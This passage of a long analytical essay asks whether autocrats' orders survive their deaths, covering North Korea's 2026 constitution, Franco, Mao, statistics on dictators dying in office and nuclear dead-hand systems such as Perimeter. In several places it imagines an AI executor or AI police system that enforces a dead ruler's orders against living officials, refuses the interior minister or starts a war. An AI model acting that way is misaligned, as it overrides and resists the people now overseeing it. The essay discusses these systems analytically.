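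After Kim Jong Il died in 2011, his son Kim Jong Un likewise invoked his father and grandfather to justify a new policy. In March 2013 he told the party's Central Committee to follow his father's legacy "without any divergence and without any compromises". He then announced a policy of building nuclear weapons and the economy in parallel, credited it to his father, and cited a speech that Kim Il Sung had given in 1962. The party newspaper suggested that Kim Jong Il had held the idea all along but that circumstances had kept him from acting on it. Kwon thought the policy was partly an attempt to repair the economic damage that Kim Jong Il's rule had done.

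An AI system might have been good at stopping this, since it could have searched everything the two dead leaders had published within a few minutes. It could have reported that a speech from 1962 was weak evidence of what Kim Jong Il wanted in 2011, and listed the times he had put the army first. But it would have had trouble with the claim that he had secretly wanted something else. Because an archive can't disprove an unrecorded wish, the system would have needed a rule to ignore any instruction without a record, and that rule would also have excluded genuine instructions. Kim Jong Il described a phone call on 6 July 1994 in which his father, Kim Il Sung, discussed relations with South Korea. If nobody recorded the call, the system would have had to disregard whatever Kim Il Sung decided in it.

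The archive would have to be complete and out of the successors' reach. The state published only excerpts of the October 1994 talk, with rows of dots marking the omitted passages.

### North Korea: quiet deletion

In that same talk, Kim Jong Il called the reunification of Korea one of his father's last wishes and said the country must achieve it "at any cost". The state publisher was still printing those words in 2022. In December 2023, Kim Jong Un declared that the two Koreas were hostile, separate states. Connor (2026) notes in *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution* that the authorities demolished the Arch of Reunification, a monument in Pyongyang, in January 2024.

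The constitution was the last to change. North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, unanimously approved a revision at its session of 22 and 23 March 2026, according to Financial News' *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026). Outsiders learned what was in it only in May, when South Korea's government released the text. The document probably combines changes from several sessions since 2021, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), so outsiders cannot date each deletion exactly.

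The new text does not mention reunification. It also drops a provision calling the document the "Kim Il Sung-Kim Jong Il Constitution", along with the passages on what the two men achieved. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) counts 21 mentions of Kim Il Sung's name in the 2023 version and one in the new one. The English translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026) has two, both in the phrase "Kim Il Sung–Kim Jong Ilism", which remains the state's only guiding ideology.

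The Institute for the Study of War thinks Kim Jong Un wanted to free himself from ideological constraints left by his father and grandfather. If so, their wishes constrained him to some extent for a time. He ruled for twelve years before giving up reunification, and took more than two more years to complete the change in the constitution. But he may also have delayed for other reasons, such as hoping to gain something from South Korea in negotiations.

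The preamble also requires officials to conduct all state affairs according to "the ideas and intentions of the Leader". Cha and Han (2026), in *북한 新헌법의 의미*, a brief for the Asan Institute in Seoul, point out that the Leader is now in effect Kim Jong Un. An AI system with the same instruction would have started following a new ruler in 1994 and again in 2011, and would have helped Kim Jong Un make the deletions.

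An AI system whose instructions named Kim Il Sung personally would have detected the changes to the constitution at once. Comparing two versions of a document is easy for a computer, and the system would need only an old copy that engineers couldn't edit. Acting on the discovery is much harder, because reunification is a goal rather than a rule, and no border guard or censor can carry it out. A system that controlled only the printing of laws could have blocked publication of the new constitution, but Kim Jong Un would still have treated the South as a foreign country. A system that controlled the army could have enforced the old goal, and it might have started a war if it took "at any cost" literally.

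Human officials did not do this. The revision needed the votes of two-thirds of the assembly's deputies, and every deputy had been elected in a district with only one candidate. As in Spain, a dictator had made parliament obedient, and it then obeyed the man who replaced him.

### What lasted

Franco's choice of successor lasted much longer than his principles. Two days before the first anniversary of his death, the Cortes voted to replace the rest of his system. Juan Carlos reigned until 2014 and his son is king today, although the monarchy now rests on a democratic constitution that voters approved in 1978.

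Less than four months after Mao died, China's leaders secretly decided to reverse Deng's dismissal. Mao Zedong Thought has lasted far longer and is still part of the party's official ideology. In March 1979, Deng made it one of four principles that nobody was to question. Later that year he endorsed a lavish claim about Mao's importance to the party that, as Teiwes and Sun point out, had also appeared in the Two Whatevers editorial.

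North Korea kept reunification as an official goal for 29 years after Kim Il Sung's death, though his successors had to do little to uphold it in most of those years. People in Pyongyang still honour him. A photograph in the Washington Examiner's *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution after 70 years* (2026) shows them paying their respects at the statues of the two dead leaders on his birthday in April 2026, weeks after the assembly voted to drop the goal.

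Most of what outlasted these rulers was useful to their successors. Juan Carlos owed his throne to Franco's decision, the Communist Party's claim to rule went back to Mao's revolution, and Kim Il Sung's heirs inherited their claim from him. Living people kept these arrangements going and could have stopped, so their survival is better evidence of a lasting regime, or of habit and affection, than of orders that outlived the ruler. An AI executor would have made the most difference to orders that went against the successors' interests, such as Franco's ban on political parties or Mao's dismissal of Deng.

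Kim Jong Il's promise about the presidency has technically held for 32 years, because nobody has succeeded his father as president. But when he proposed abolishing the post in 1994, he described the president as the head of state, and the 2026 constitution gives that title to Kim Jong Un.

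## What usually follows when an autocrat dies in office

Many autocrats besides Franco, Mao and Kim Il Sung have died in office since 1945, and most of those deaths drew less attention. Islam Karimov had led Uzbekistan since independence when he died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, did so instead. Two months later, the political system was still intact.

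When an autocrat dies in office, the regime typically stays intact, according to the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016). Their paper, *When Dictators Die*, covers the 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. It counts a regime as intact if the same group holds power under the same rules for governing. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares these deaths with other ways autocrats leave office, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

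| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell, another autocracy followed | 70% | 54% |

The 70 per cent in the last row is based on very few cases. If 87 per cent of 79 regimes survived, only about ten fell.

An earlier article by the same two authors puts the survival rate at 92 per cent. It also covers 79 deaths, but from 1946 to 2014, according to a repost (Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*). The two rates differ by about four regimes, and neither article explains why. The 92 per cent figure has no time limit, so it may leave out regimes that fell some months after the death. The list of deaths also seems to have changed. The earlier article's examples include Hugo Chávez of Venezuela,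 whose death in 2013 falls outside the later article's dates. The 87 per cent figure is safer because it measures survival over a definite period.

### Why the ruler's circle holds together

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that a dictator who lasts until a natural death, unlike one removed in a coup, leaves behind officials who had so far chosen to support him. Those officials want to keep their "privileged access to the spoils of office", as the pair put it in a quotation from a university press release on the study, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). They could all lose their jobs if they fought over the succession, so they usually agree on a successor.

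Natural deaths may be less stabilising than they look in comparison with other exits. A revolt often removes the ruler and the regime together, so fewer regimes survive one. The rulers who died in office had also been unusually secure, with an average of 16 years in power against seven for the others. A fairer comparison would be with equally secure regimes whose rulers stayed alive, and a 13 per cent chance of collapse by the following year might look high next to theirs.

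The risk also depends on how much power was concentrated in the ruler. Highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed after 22 per cent of deaths, compared with 6 per cent for dictatorships with stronger institutions. Frantz gave a similar figure in *A very grim portrait*, a 2023 interview with Lyutova, saying that personalist regimes survive the leader's death about 80 per cent of the time. She thought their officials had particular reason to support a successor, since a new regime would be unlikely to employ them.

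None of this reasoning applies to an AI police service, which has no job to lose and no share in the spoils. It might even obstruct the elite's choice of successor. If Uzbekistan's police had been an AI system that strictly followed the constitution, it would have recognised the chairman of the Senate as Karimov's successor, and the elite would have had to get around its own police to install its preferred candidate.

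### If dictators did not age

Many autocrats lose power long before age can kill them. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that dictators who didn't age would rule only about four years longer on average, on top of an average reign of about 12 years. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of losing power at any given time, and then removed the effect of ageing. He gave the estimate in an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

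In Sandberg's account, new dictators are at high risk of losing power because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their rivals, then gradually rises again, partly because of age. But most dictators are overthrown by people around them, and that threat would remain even if the dictator stayed young.

Sandberg called this "a little statistical model" he had been playing around with, and he doesn't appear to have published it as a paper. That makes it hard to check which rulers he counted or how uncertain the four-year figure is.

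Individual dictators probably also differ widely from the average. Eternal youth would not prolong the rule of a dictator whose generals would have killed him in his third year, but it might add decades for one who would otherwise have died of natural causes after thirty years in power. Such natural deaths are common among long-serving rulers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examined autocrats in power between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs. Among personalist leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, 40 per cent of exits were deaths in office, rising to half among those aged 65 or over. Sandberg's estimate is therefore compatible with the economist Bryan Caplan's view that an unageing Stalin would probably still be ruling Russia.

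### How growth changes after a leader dies

A regime can survive while the country it governs changes a good deal. Economic growth may change, for example, but simply comparing growth before and after a leader's departure is misleading because a bad economy can itself bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, leaving out assassinations because they may have political causes. The timing of a stroke or a plane crash has nothing to do with the economy, so these deaths work as a natural experiment.

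They found 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, of which 57 had usable growth figures. For each of those 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the change was larger than the normal variation in that country's growth.

Suppose yearly growth varies randomly with standard deviation σ. The difference between two *T*-year averages then has variance 2σ²/*T*, even if leaders have no effect at all. Jones and Olken divided the square of each observed change by this variance and averaged the results to get a number they called *J*. If leaders made no difference, *J* should be close to 1. It was 1.31. Assuming that a leader's quality tells you nothing about the successor's, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

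θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*).

With σ at 6 percentage points and *T* at five years, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, enough to make an economy about 23 per cent larger after a decade. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was exactly 1.00, so their deaths had no detectable effect. The other six leaders were unclassified. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero.

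The result held up fairly well. Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual. Past growth didn't predict when leaders died. The effect for autocrats also remained when Jones and Olken left out the first two years after each death, so temporary turmoil is an unlikely explanation. But for the full group of leaders, one of their two main tests gave a 6 per cent probability of changes this large occurring by chance, which is only moderate evidence.

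Later studies disagree about how much leaders matter. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different statistical method and also found that political leaders have significant effects, particularly outside democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, tried to measure each leader's contribution. In the working-paper version, they reported that few leaders had a statistically significant effect and that non-democratic leaders were no more likely to have one than democratic ones.

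Much of the disagreement comes from whether an effect is measured across a group of countries or in each one separately. On Jones and Olken's figures, chance alone makes growth in adjacent five-year periods differ by about 3.8 points a year (one standard deviation). An effect of 2 points is therefore easy to miss in any one country, though it may show up across 29. That doesn't explain why autocrats don't stand out in Easterly and Pennings's results, unless growth in autocracies is also harder to measure.

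### Regimes that survive while policies change

Samora Machel led the guerrilla movement Frelimo and set up a one-party communist state in Mozambique in 1975. He nationalised all private land, most of the Portuguese settlers fled, and a new insurgency began. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under his rule. Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the insurgents. From Machel's death to the end of the study, the economy grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year. The regime survived under Frelimo, but Machel's main economic policies did not. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* remarks that "survival and continuity are not the same", because the reversals after Stalin's death also happened under the party he had led.

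The two sets of statistics fit this pattern but don't quite prove it. Jones and Olken didn't separate the regimes that survived a death from those that fell. In Guinea, one of their most dramatic cases, soldiers seized power days after Sékou Touré died in 1984, dissolved the ruling party and abolished the constitution, so the change in growth there followed a change of regime. At the rate Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found, about four of the 29 autocracies would have fallen in this way. Regimes without strong parties are also the most likely to collapse, and the growth effect was strongest among the nine autocrats who ruled without parties and undetectable among the 15 who had them.

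Economic growth is also only an indirect measure of whether a dead ruler's orders stay in force. It may change because the new ruler repeals a decree, or because he appoints a competent finance minister and repeals nothing. When Jones and Olken looked at policy more directly, they found that inflation changed significantly after autocrats died, which suggests a change in monetary policy. They found no strong evidence of changes in government spending or trade. Wars didn't start or stop unusually often either, though wars are rare enough that the test could have missed an effect.

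The harshest orders may be among the first to weaken. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) report that repression tends to ease within five years of an autocrat's exit, most of all after long personalist rule. Their finding covers exits of every kind, not only deaths, and some of the easing may be a return to normal, since repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign. But Frantz told Lyutova that repression in North Korea probably got worse under Kim Jong Un.

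Policies that the elite supports are more likely to outlast the ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expected Russia to keep seeking great-power status after Vladimir Putin, because most of its elite wants that, but thought a new leader might reverse course in Ukraine in exchange for sanctions relief. A year later, Frantz considered it very likely that a successor would continue the war if Putin died in office. The change between these two forecasts shows how hard it is to predict from the general pattern whether a successor will keep a particular order in force.

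In Syria, a dead ruler's way of governing may have survived his successor's attempt to change it. Bashar al-Assad inherited the presidency from his father in 2000. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's earlier account, he began to release political prisoners and loosen controls on the press, but influential figures from his father's regime obstructed him. He later ruled so brutally that it is hard to know how much he wanted the reforms. If he did want them, this case comes closer than most to a dead ruler's orders surviving him, but the people who blocked the reforms were alive and protecting their own positions.

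### What would measure order survival

None of these studies tracks what happened to particular orders. A researcher could take the deaths Jones and Olken used, list the decrees, bans and detention orders each ruler had in force the day before the death, and record whether officials were still enforcing each one a month, a year and five years later. Enforcement matters more than the text, because a ban can stay in the statute book long after the police stop arresting anyone under it. For the invented president's order about insults, the researcher would count arrests.

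Living rulers also drop their own orders, so a count of the orders that lapse after a ruler's death needs a baseline. Suppose a ruler has a hundred orders in force and usually abandons ten a year. If thirty lapse in the year after the death, the death accounts for about twenty of them. The other seventy may remain only because the successor likes them or hasn't got round to repealing them. To learn whether they could survive opposition, a researcher would need to know whether anyone in power had tried to cancel each one and what happened. Cabinet minutes and diaries might show this, but they usually become available only decades later.

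Almost every order in such a dataset would probably be one that a living person could cancel. The dataset would be more useful for finding out which orders successors drop soonest.

Existing data on leaders would be a poor starting point for studying incapacity. The dataset behind the 2022 article, which builds on work by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, records whoever holds power in practice, so Putin counts as Russia's leader even for the four years when Dmitry Medvedev was president. This approach works when a healthy ruler governs without holding the formal office, but it works less well for a ruler such as Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika, whose part in his government's decisions was disputed. According to the 2022 article, he removed senior officers from their posts in 2014, the year after his stroke.

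## Nuclear forces prepared to act after the leadership is dead

Nuclear planners have to prepare for a first strike that kills the president, the defence minister and most of the generals before any of them can respond. One solution is *pre-delegation*, in which a leader authorises subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions if they cannot reach the leader. Another is a *dead-hand system*, a mechanism that carries out a prepared order, or lets others carry it out, once the leadership appears to be destroyed. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. It is probably the closest any government has come to a machine that acts on a dead ruler's instructions.

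### From the first alarm to the launch order

Most of what outsiders know about Soviet nuclear command comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for that order. If radars or satellites reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central command, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". Because this was not yet an order to fire, they could send it on fairly weak evidence and then wait to see whether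 nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

The preliminary command also covered the possibility that the leaders would die before deciding. It authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the checks in more detail. It is a journalist's account, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build the system. Once a senior official had switched it on, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If they indicated a nuclear explosion, it tested the lines to the General Staff's war room. If a line still worked and no further sign of attack came for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, since someone who could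 order a counterattack was presumably alive. If the lines were dead, it passed launch authority directly to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, who could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

If the people in the bunker went ahead, rockets carrying radio transmitters would take off from hardened silos and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for this communication system, which bypassed every intermediate headquarters, but most writers use it for the whole arrangement.

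The Soviet military tested the radio link on 13 November 1984. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a station near Moscow sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a heavy intercontinental missile there, which then launched toward a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

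### Whether the crew had a choice

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, made the system public in that 1993 article. He wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest, including composing a launch order with its unlock codes, was "totally automated". His sources were Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

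Yarynich gave Thompson a different account in 2009. He said the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. He also said that the people in the bunker "can" launch if sensors detected explosions and all communications were broken, stressing the word "can".

Blair and Yarynich agree that there were people in the bunker but disagree about whether those people had a decision to make or only a procedure to follow. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" while warning the enemy that they had done so. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. These documents support Yarynich's account and are better evidence than anyone's recollections. But Podvig adds that it is unknown how much autonomy the crew had, and Blair's *Mad Fiction*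 (2014) still described an apparatus that "automated retaliation".

The freedom to refuse might have made little difference in practice. The officer would have been underground, with a checklist, a failed phone line and every sign that the country above had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, Yarynich said he didn't know.

If Yarynich is right, the dead leaders would have left the crew permission to fire, not a command. A living officer would then have made the last decision, and Perimeter was an elaborate form of pre-delegation. If Blair's first account is right, Perimeter was much closer to order survival.

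### Whether it kept leaders from firing early

Several of Perimeter's defenders say its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". After the United States stationed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, planners in Moscow expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who thought the strike would destroy the ability to retaliate had a strong reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the warning proved false.

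This would help explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which otherwise looks like a serious mistake, since a deterrent cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Barrett's RAND study *False Alarms, True Dangers* suggests that the most important audience may have been Soviet generals, who would agree to wait only if they trusted that they could still retaliate. But Thompson also reports a simpler reason for the secrecy, a fear that the Americans would work out how to disable the system.

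The argument is plausible, although it comes partly from people with reason to be proud of the system, and none of them gives an example of a leader who held back because of it. It also depends on how tempted Soviet leaders were to fire first. Podvig thinks they had neither the means nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces, and that they expected to retaliate with whatever survived. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Podvig is right, there was less recklessness for Perimeter to restrain. Blair argued in 2014 that doubts about every method of retaliation, including "doomsday machinery", grew until both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis. On that view, the leaders did need restraining, but Perimeter did not reassure them enough to restrain them.

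### Perimeter today

In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed to a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin (2019) reports this in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, but describes the system's characteristics and capabilities as unknown. He also mentions a claim, which he calls unconfirmed, that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. In *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized*, the blog Russian Defense Policy translated a report from the Interfax news agency that Russia had modernised Perimeter. The report accompanied an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces.

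Russia has continued to invest in nuclear command more generally. *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (The Moscow Times, 2020) reports that Putin urged officials to think about what will happen "tomorrow and the day after tomorrow", however advanced the present systems may be. Podvig thinks today's procedures may differ in some respects from the Soviet ones. Russia's published doctrine now allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, before anything has exploded, but he suspects the basic practice is still to wait for explosions.

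### Inferring a death from silence

A bunker can lose contact with the leadership when the leadership is probably still alive. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy has destroyed the leadership. Destruction always cuts the links to the bunker, but the links also fail for ordinary reasons on 1 day in 100. In a million such days, the leadership is destroyed on 100, and the links fail on about 10,000 others. When the bunker loses contact, the chance that the leadership has been destroyed is about 100 in 10,100, or 1 per cent.

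Now add a sensor that always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, independently of the links. It goes off on all 100 days when the leadership is destroyed, but on only about 10 of the 10,000 days with an ordinary link failure. Silence and an alarm together therefore imply a chance of 100 in 110, or about 91 per cent. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of destruction, *f* the rate of ordinary link failures and *a* the sensor's false-alarm rate, the chance is

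*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*fa*).

Like the calculation for votes among copies of an AI model, this formula assumes that failures are independent. Barrett describes a scenario in which one event causes both failures. Terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in the Moscow region during a crisis with the United States, and the blast trips the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters at the same moment. The table keeps the same figures but assumes that whatever causes some of the ordinary link failures also sets off the sensor.

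| Link failures whose cause also sets off the sensor | Chance that the leadership is destroyed, given silence and an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

If only one link failure in a hundred has such a cause, the crew's confidence should fall to about 50%. More sensors of the same kind would not help much, because the same blast would set them all off. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of teaching slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warns that too many sensors can even make errors more likely, because they make the data harder to process and create more ways for everything to fail together.

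Natural events can also resemble an attack. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, according to Barrett. When one exploded over the Pacific in October 1990, US satellites registered a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to identify the cause. An asteroid could cause a false alarm in Perimeter only if it exploded near Moscow at about the time the links failed.

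Switching the system on only in a crisis changes the starting odds that the leadership has been destroyed. If that chance is 1 in 100, silence alone raises it to about 50 per cent. But a crisis also strains the links, which in Barrett's scenario are already failing under heavy use and cyberattacks before the bomb goes off. If ordinary failures rise to 1 in 10, silence raises the chance to only about 9 per cent.

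Correctly inferring that the leaders are dead doesn't reveal who killed them. The official in Barrett's bunker has the means to fire at the United States but doesn't know that the terrorists who killed the leaders have just set off another bomb near Washington.

In the United States, people normally examine warnings before leaders have to act on them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) cites a count of 1,500 to 2,000 events a year in 1979 and 1980 that led US warning centres to hold a conference call. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening. A bunker crew cut off from everyone else could not hold such a call.

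The invented president's police system would face a similar problem if it were told to stop when the president died. A week without a fingerprint might mean that the president had died or gone on holiday, or that the scanner had broken. The system could wait for television to confirm the death, but plotters who cut the palace phone lines would probably seize the television station on the same night. Unlike Perimeter, which needed evidence of death before it could act, a police system following a standing order can carry on without any.

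Blair explained in 2014 that an American squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles has five launch crews, and that one crew's vote to launch takes effect after a delay of at least thirty minutes unless another crew vetoes it. This procedure doesn't require anyone to determine whether the silent crews are dead or agree with the vote. A ruler could similarly let a new order take effect unless a named official objected within a month. But this would treat silence as consent, much as Hobbes did, even if the official had died and could not object.

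### Orders left with people

The United States relied more on people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, with a crew who could order a retaliatory strike if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. It also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders. According to Blair's 2014 essay, launch crews had to read the order aloud into a recording device before firing the rockets, and the Air Force chose the readers partly for their sonorous voices. Thompson reports that the United States never combined such rockets with sensors into a single system, because it feared an accident.

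President Eisenhower gave senior commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions if they could not reach him. According to Blair's 1993 article, the typical conditions were lost communications with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are nearly the same. Such delegation of authority to American commanders lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

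Eisenhower's letters also outlasted his presidency. President Kennedy's advisers thought they invited an unauthorised launch and wanted him to end the practice. Kennedy worried about how the Defense Department would react if he overruled a revered general, and he neither signed new letters nor revoked the old ones. According to Blair, General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was certain he could still order an attack if he lost contact with Kennedy. Hobbes would have said that the letters had become Kennedy's because he could have cancelled them. But if a Soviet missile had killed Kennedy that October, Power would have been acting on written instructions from a president who had left office almost two years earlier.

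Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to act in the prime minister's place are dead. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use personal judgment or join an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so no submarine should go to sea under a former leader's instructions.

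The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is another inference from silence, and the submarine's own radio could fail, so a sensible commander would also need other evidence. A letter can also contain an order not to fire, which Perimeter could not convey. If the letter leaves the decision to the commander, the dead prime minister has delegated it rather than given an order.

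### North Korea's law and constitution

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that requires its nuclear forces to strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers their command and control system. Article 89 of the country's new constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The constitution does not require automatic retaliation if Kim is killed, although many news reports in May 2026 said it did, conflating it with the 2022 law.

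Delegation under Article 89 is optional, and the article doesn't cover a chairman who dies before delegating. The 2022 clause applies without any further decision by Kim, but only after an attack, so his death from natural causes would not trigger it. The word "automatically" could refer to a machine or to officers who fire without waiting for orders, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has connected sensors to launch equipment as the Soviet Union did.

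Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. The institute also writes at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, although its own translation of the article uses "may". 38 North thinks the constitution probably codifies plans that have existed for years, and that the 2022 law already provided for them. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a prearranged strike counts as delegated authority.

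Both accounts give similar reasons for the change. South Korea has announced plans for precision strikes on the North's leadership, and Kim wants his enemies to believe that killing him would not prevent a nuclear response. His missiles are also increasingly mobile and dispersed, so their crews could easily lose contact with Pyongyang. But a disloyal general could misuse the authority to fire without him, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks it is unclear whether Kim would delegate in practice. He could limit the risk by delegating only once a war seemed close, much as Soviet leaders planned to activate Perimeter only in a crisis. Subordinates can also act on advance instructions in a conventional war, as Iran's forces reportedly did in 2026.

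### A proposed American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed on the website War on the Rocks that the United States consider a dead-hand system based on AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening a president's time to respond, perhaps to almost nothing. They said an AI system with predetermined responses could detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct the strategic forces faster than people could.

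Critics replied that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on which to train such a system, and that past false alarms are a reason not to respond faster. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and promoted AI for many other military uses, said the next month that his immediate answer to the proposal was no. The proposal is also in tension with the best argument for Perimeter, which is that it allowed Soviet leaders to wait because the reserve post would act only after nuclear explosions. A system built to respond before the missiles arrived would have to rely on warnings, which are much easier to get wrong.

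In the best-known case of a person stopping a false alarm, in September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. Ryabikhin writes that the satellite system's designers later removed the visual channel that operators used. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator was less well trained and might be emotional. Under the procedure he describes, the warning level rises automatically, and the operator can only use a separate channel to argue that the report should be blocked.

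In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is a binding treaty with inspections.

The 2024 wording does not specify whether the human must be alive at launch. A president could decide in advance, leave a machine to carry out the decision after the president's death, and claim that a human had made it. This would be harder under the 2022 commitment, which covers execution as well as the decision. A British submarine would satisfy both, because a prime minister writes the letter and a living commander has to open it and give the order.

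### One prepared act

Perimeter had only one act to perform, so it avoided most of the difficulties of keeping a dead ruler's orders in force. Its launch order was a code, so its meaning could not change over time. The radio rockets had to work for only about half an hour. Before any launch, living engineers maintained the system, and living leaders had to switch it on, perhaps minutes before they died.

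Perimeter also left launch authority with the leadership as long as the bunker had a working line to the General Staff. The president's police system, by contrast, would refuse the interior minister. No nuclear system in this section was built to resist living superiors in that way, so their history offers little evidence about whether an AI system could do it.

No government has used one of these arrangements in earnest. The 1984 test showed that a rocket could relay a launch order, but not whether a crew would give one or what would happen afterwards.

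Ending a nuclear war would still take someone with authority. Blair noted in 2014 that American forces and command posts held special codes for an order to stop, which would have set a time for the strikes to end. If everyone authorized to send that order were dead, the survivors would have to agree on who could send it, and then on who could negotiate with the enemy, command the remaining troops and distribute food.

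## Iran after the killing of Ali Khamenei

In 2026 Iran carried out a conventional military plan for the death of its leader, though no government has had to carry out a nuclear one. On 28 February, American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989 and had the final say on all matters of state. The first day's strikes also killed the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite force that protects the regime. Iran still kept firing missiles and drones across the Middle East, partly on instructions its units had received beforehand.

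Eight days after Khamenei was killed, clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. By late August, Iranians had not seen or heard their new leader, and it was unclear how much he was deciding.

### Thirty-one provincial commands

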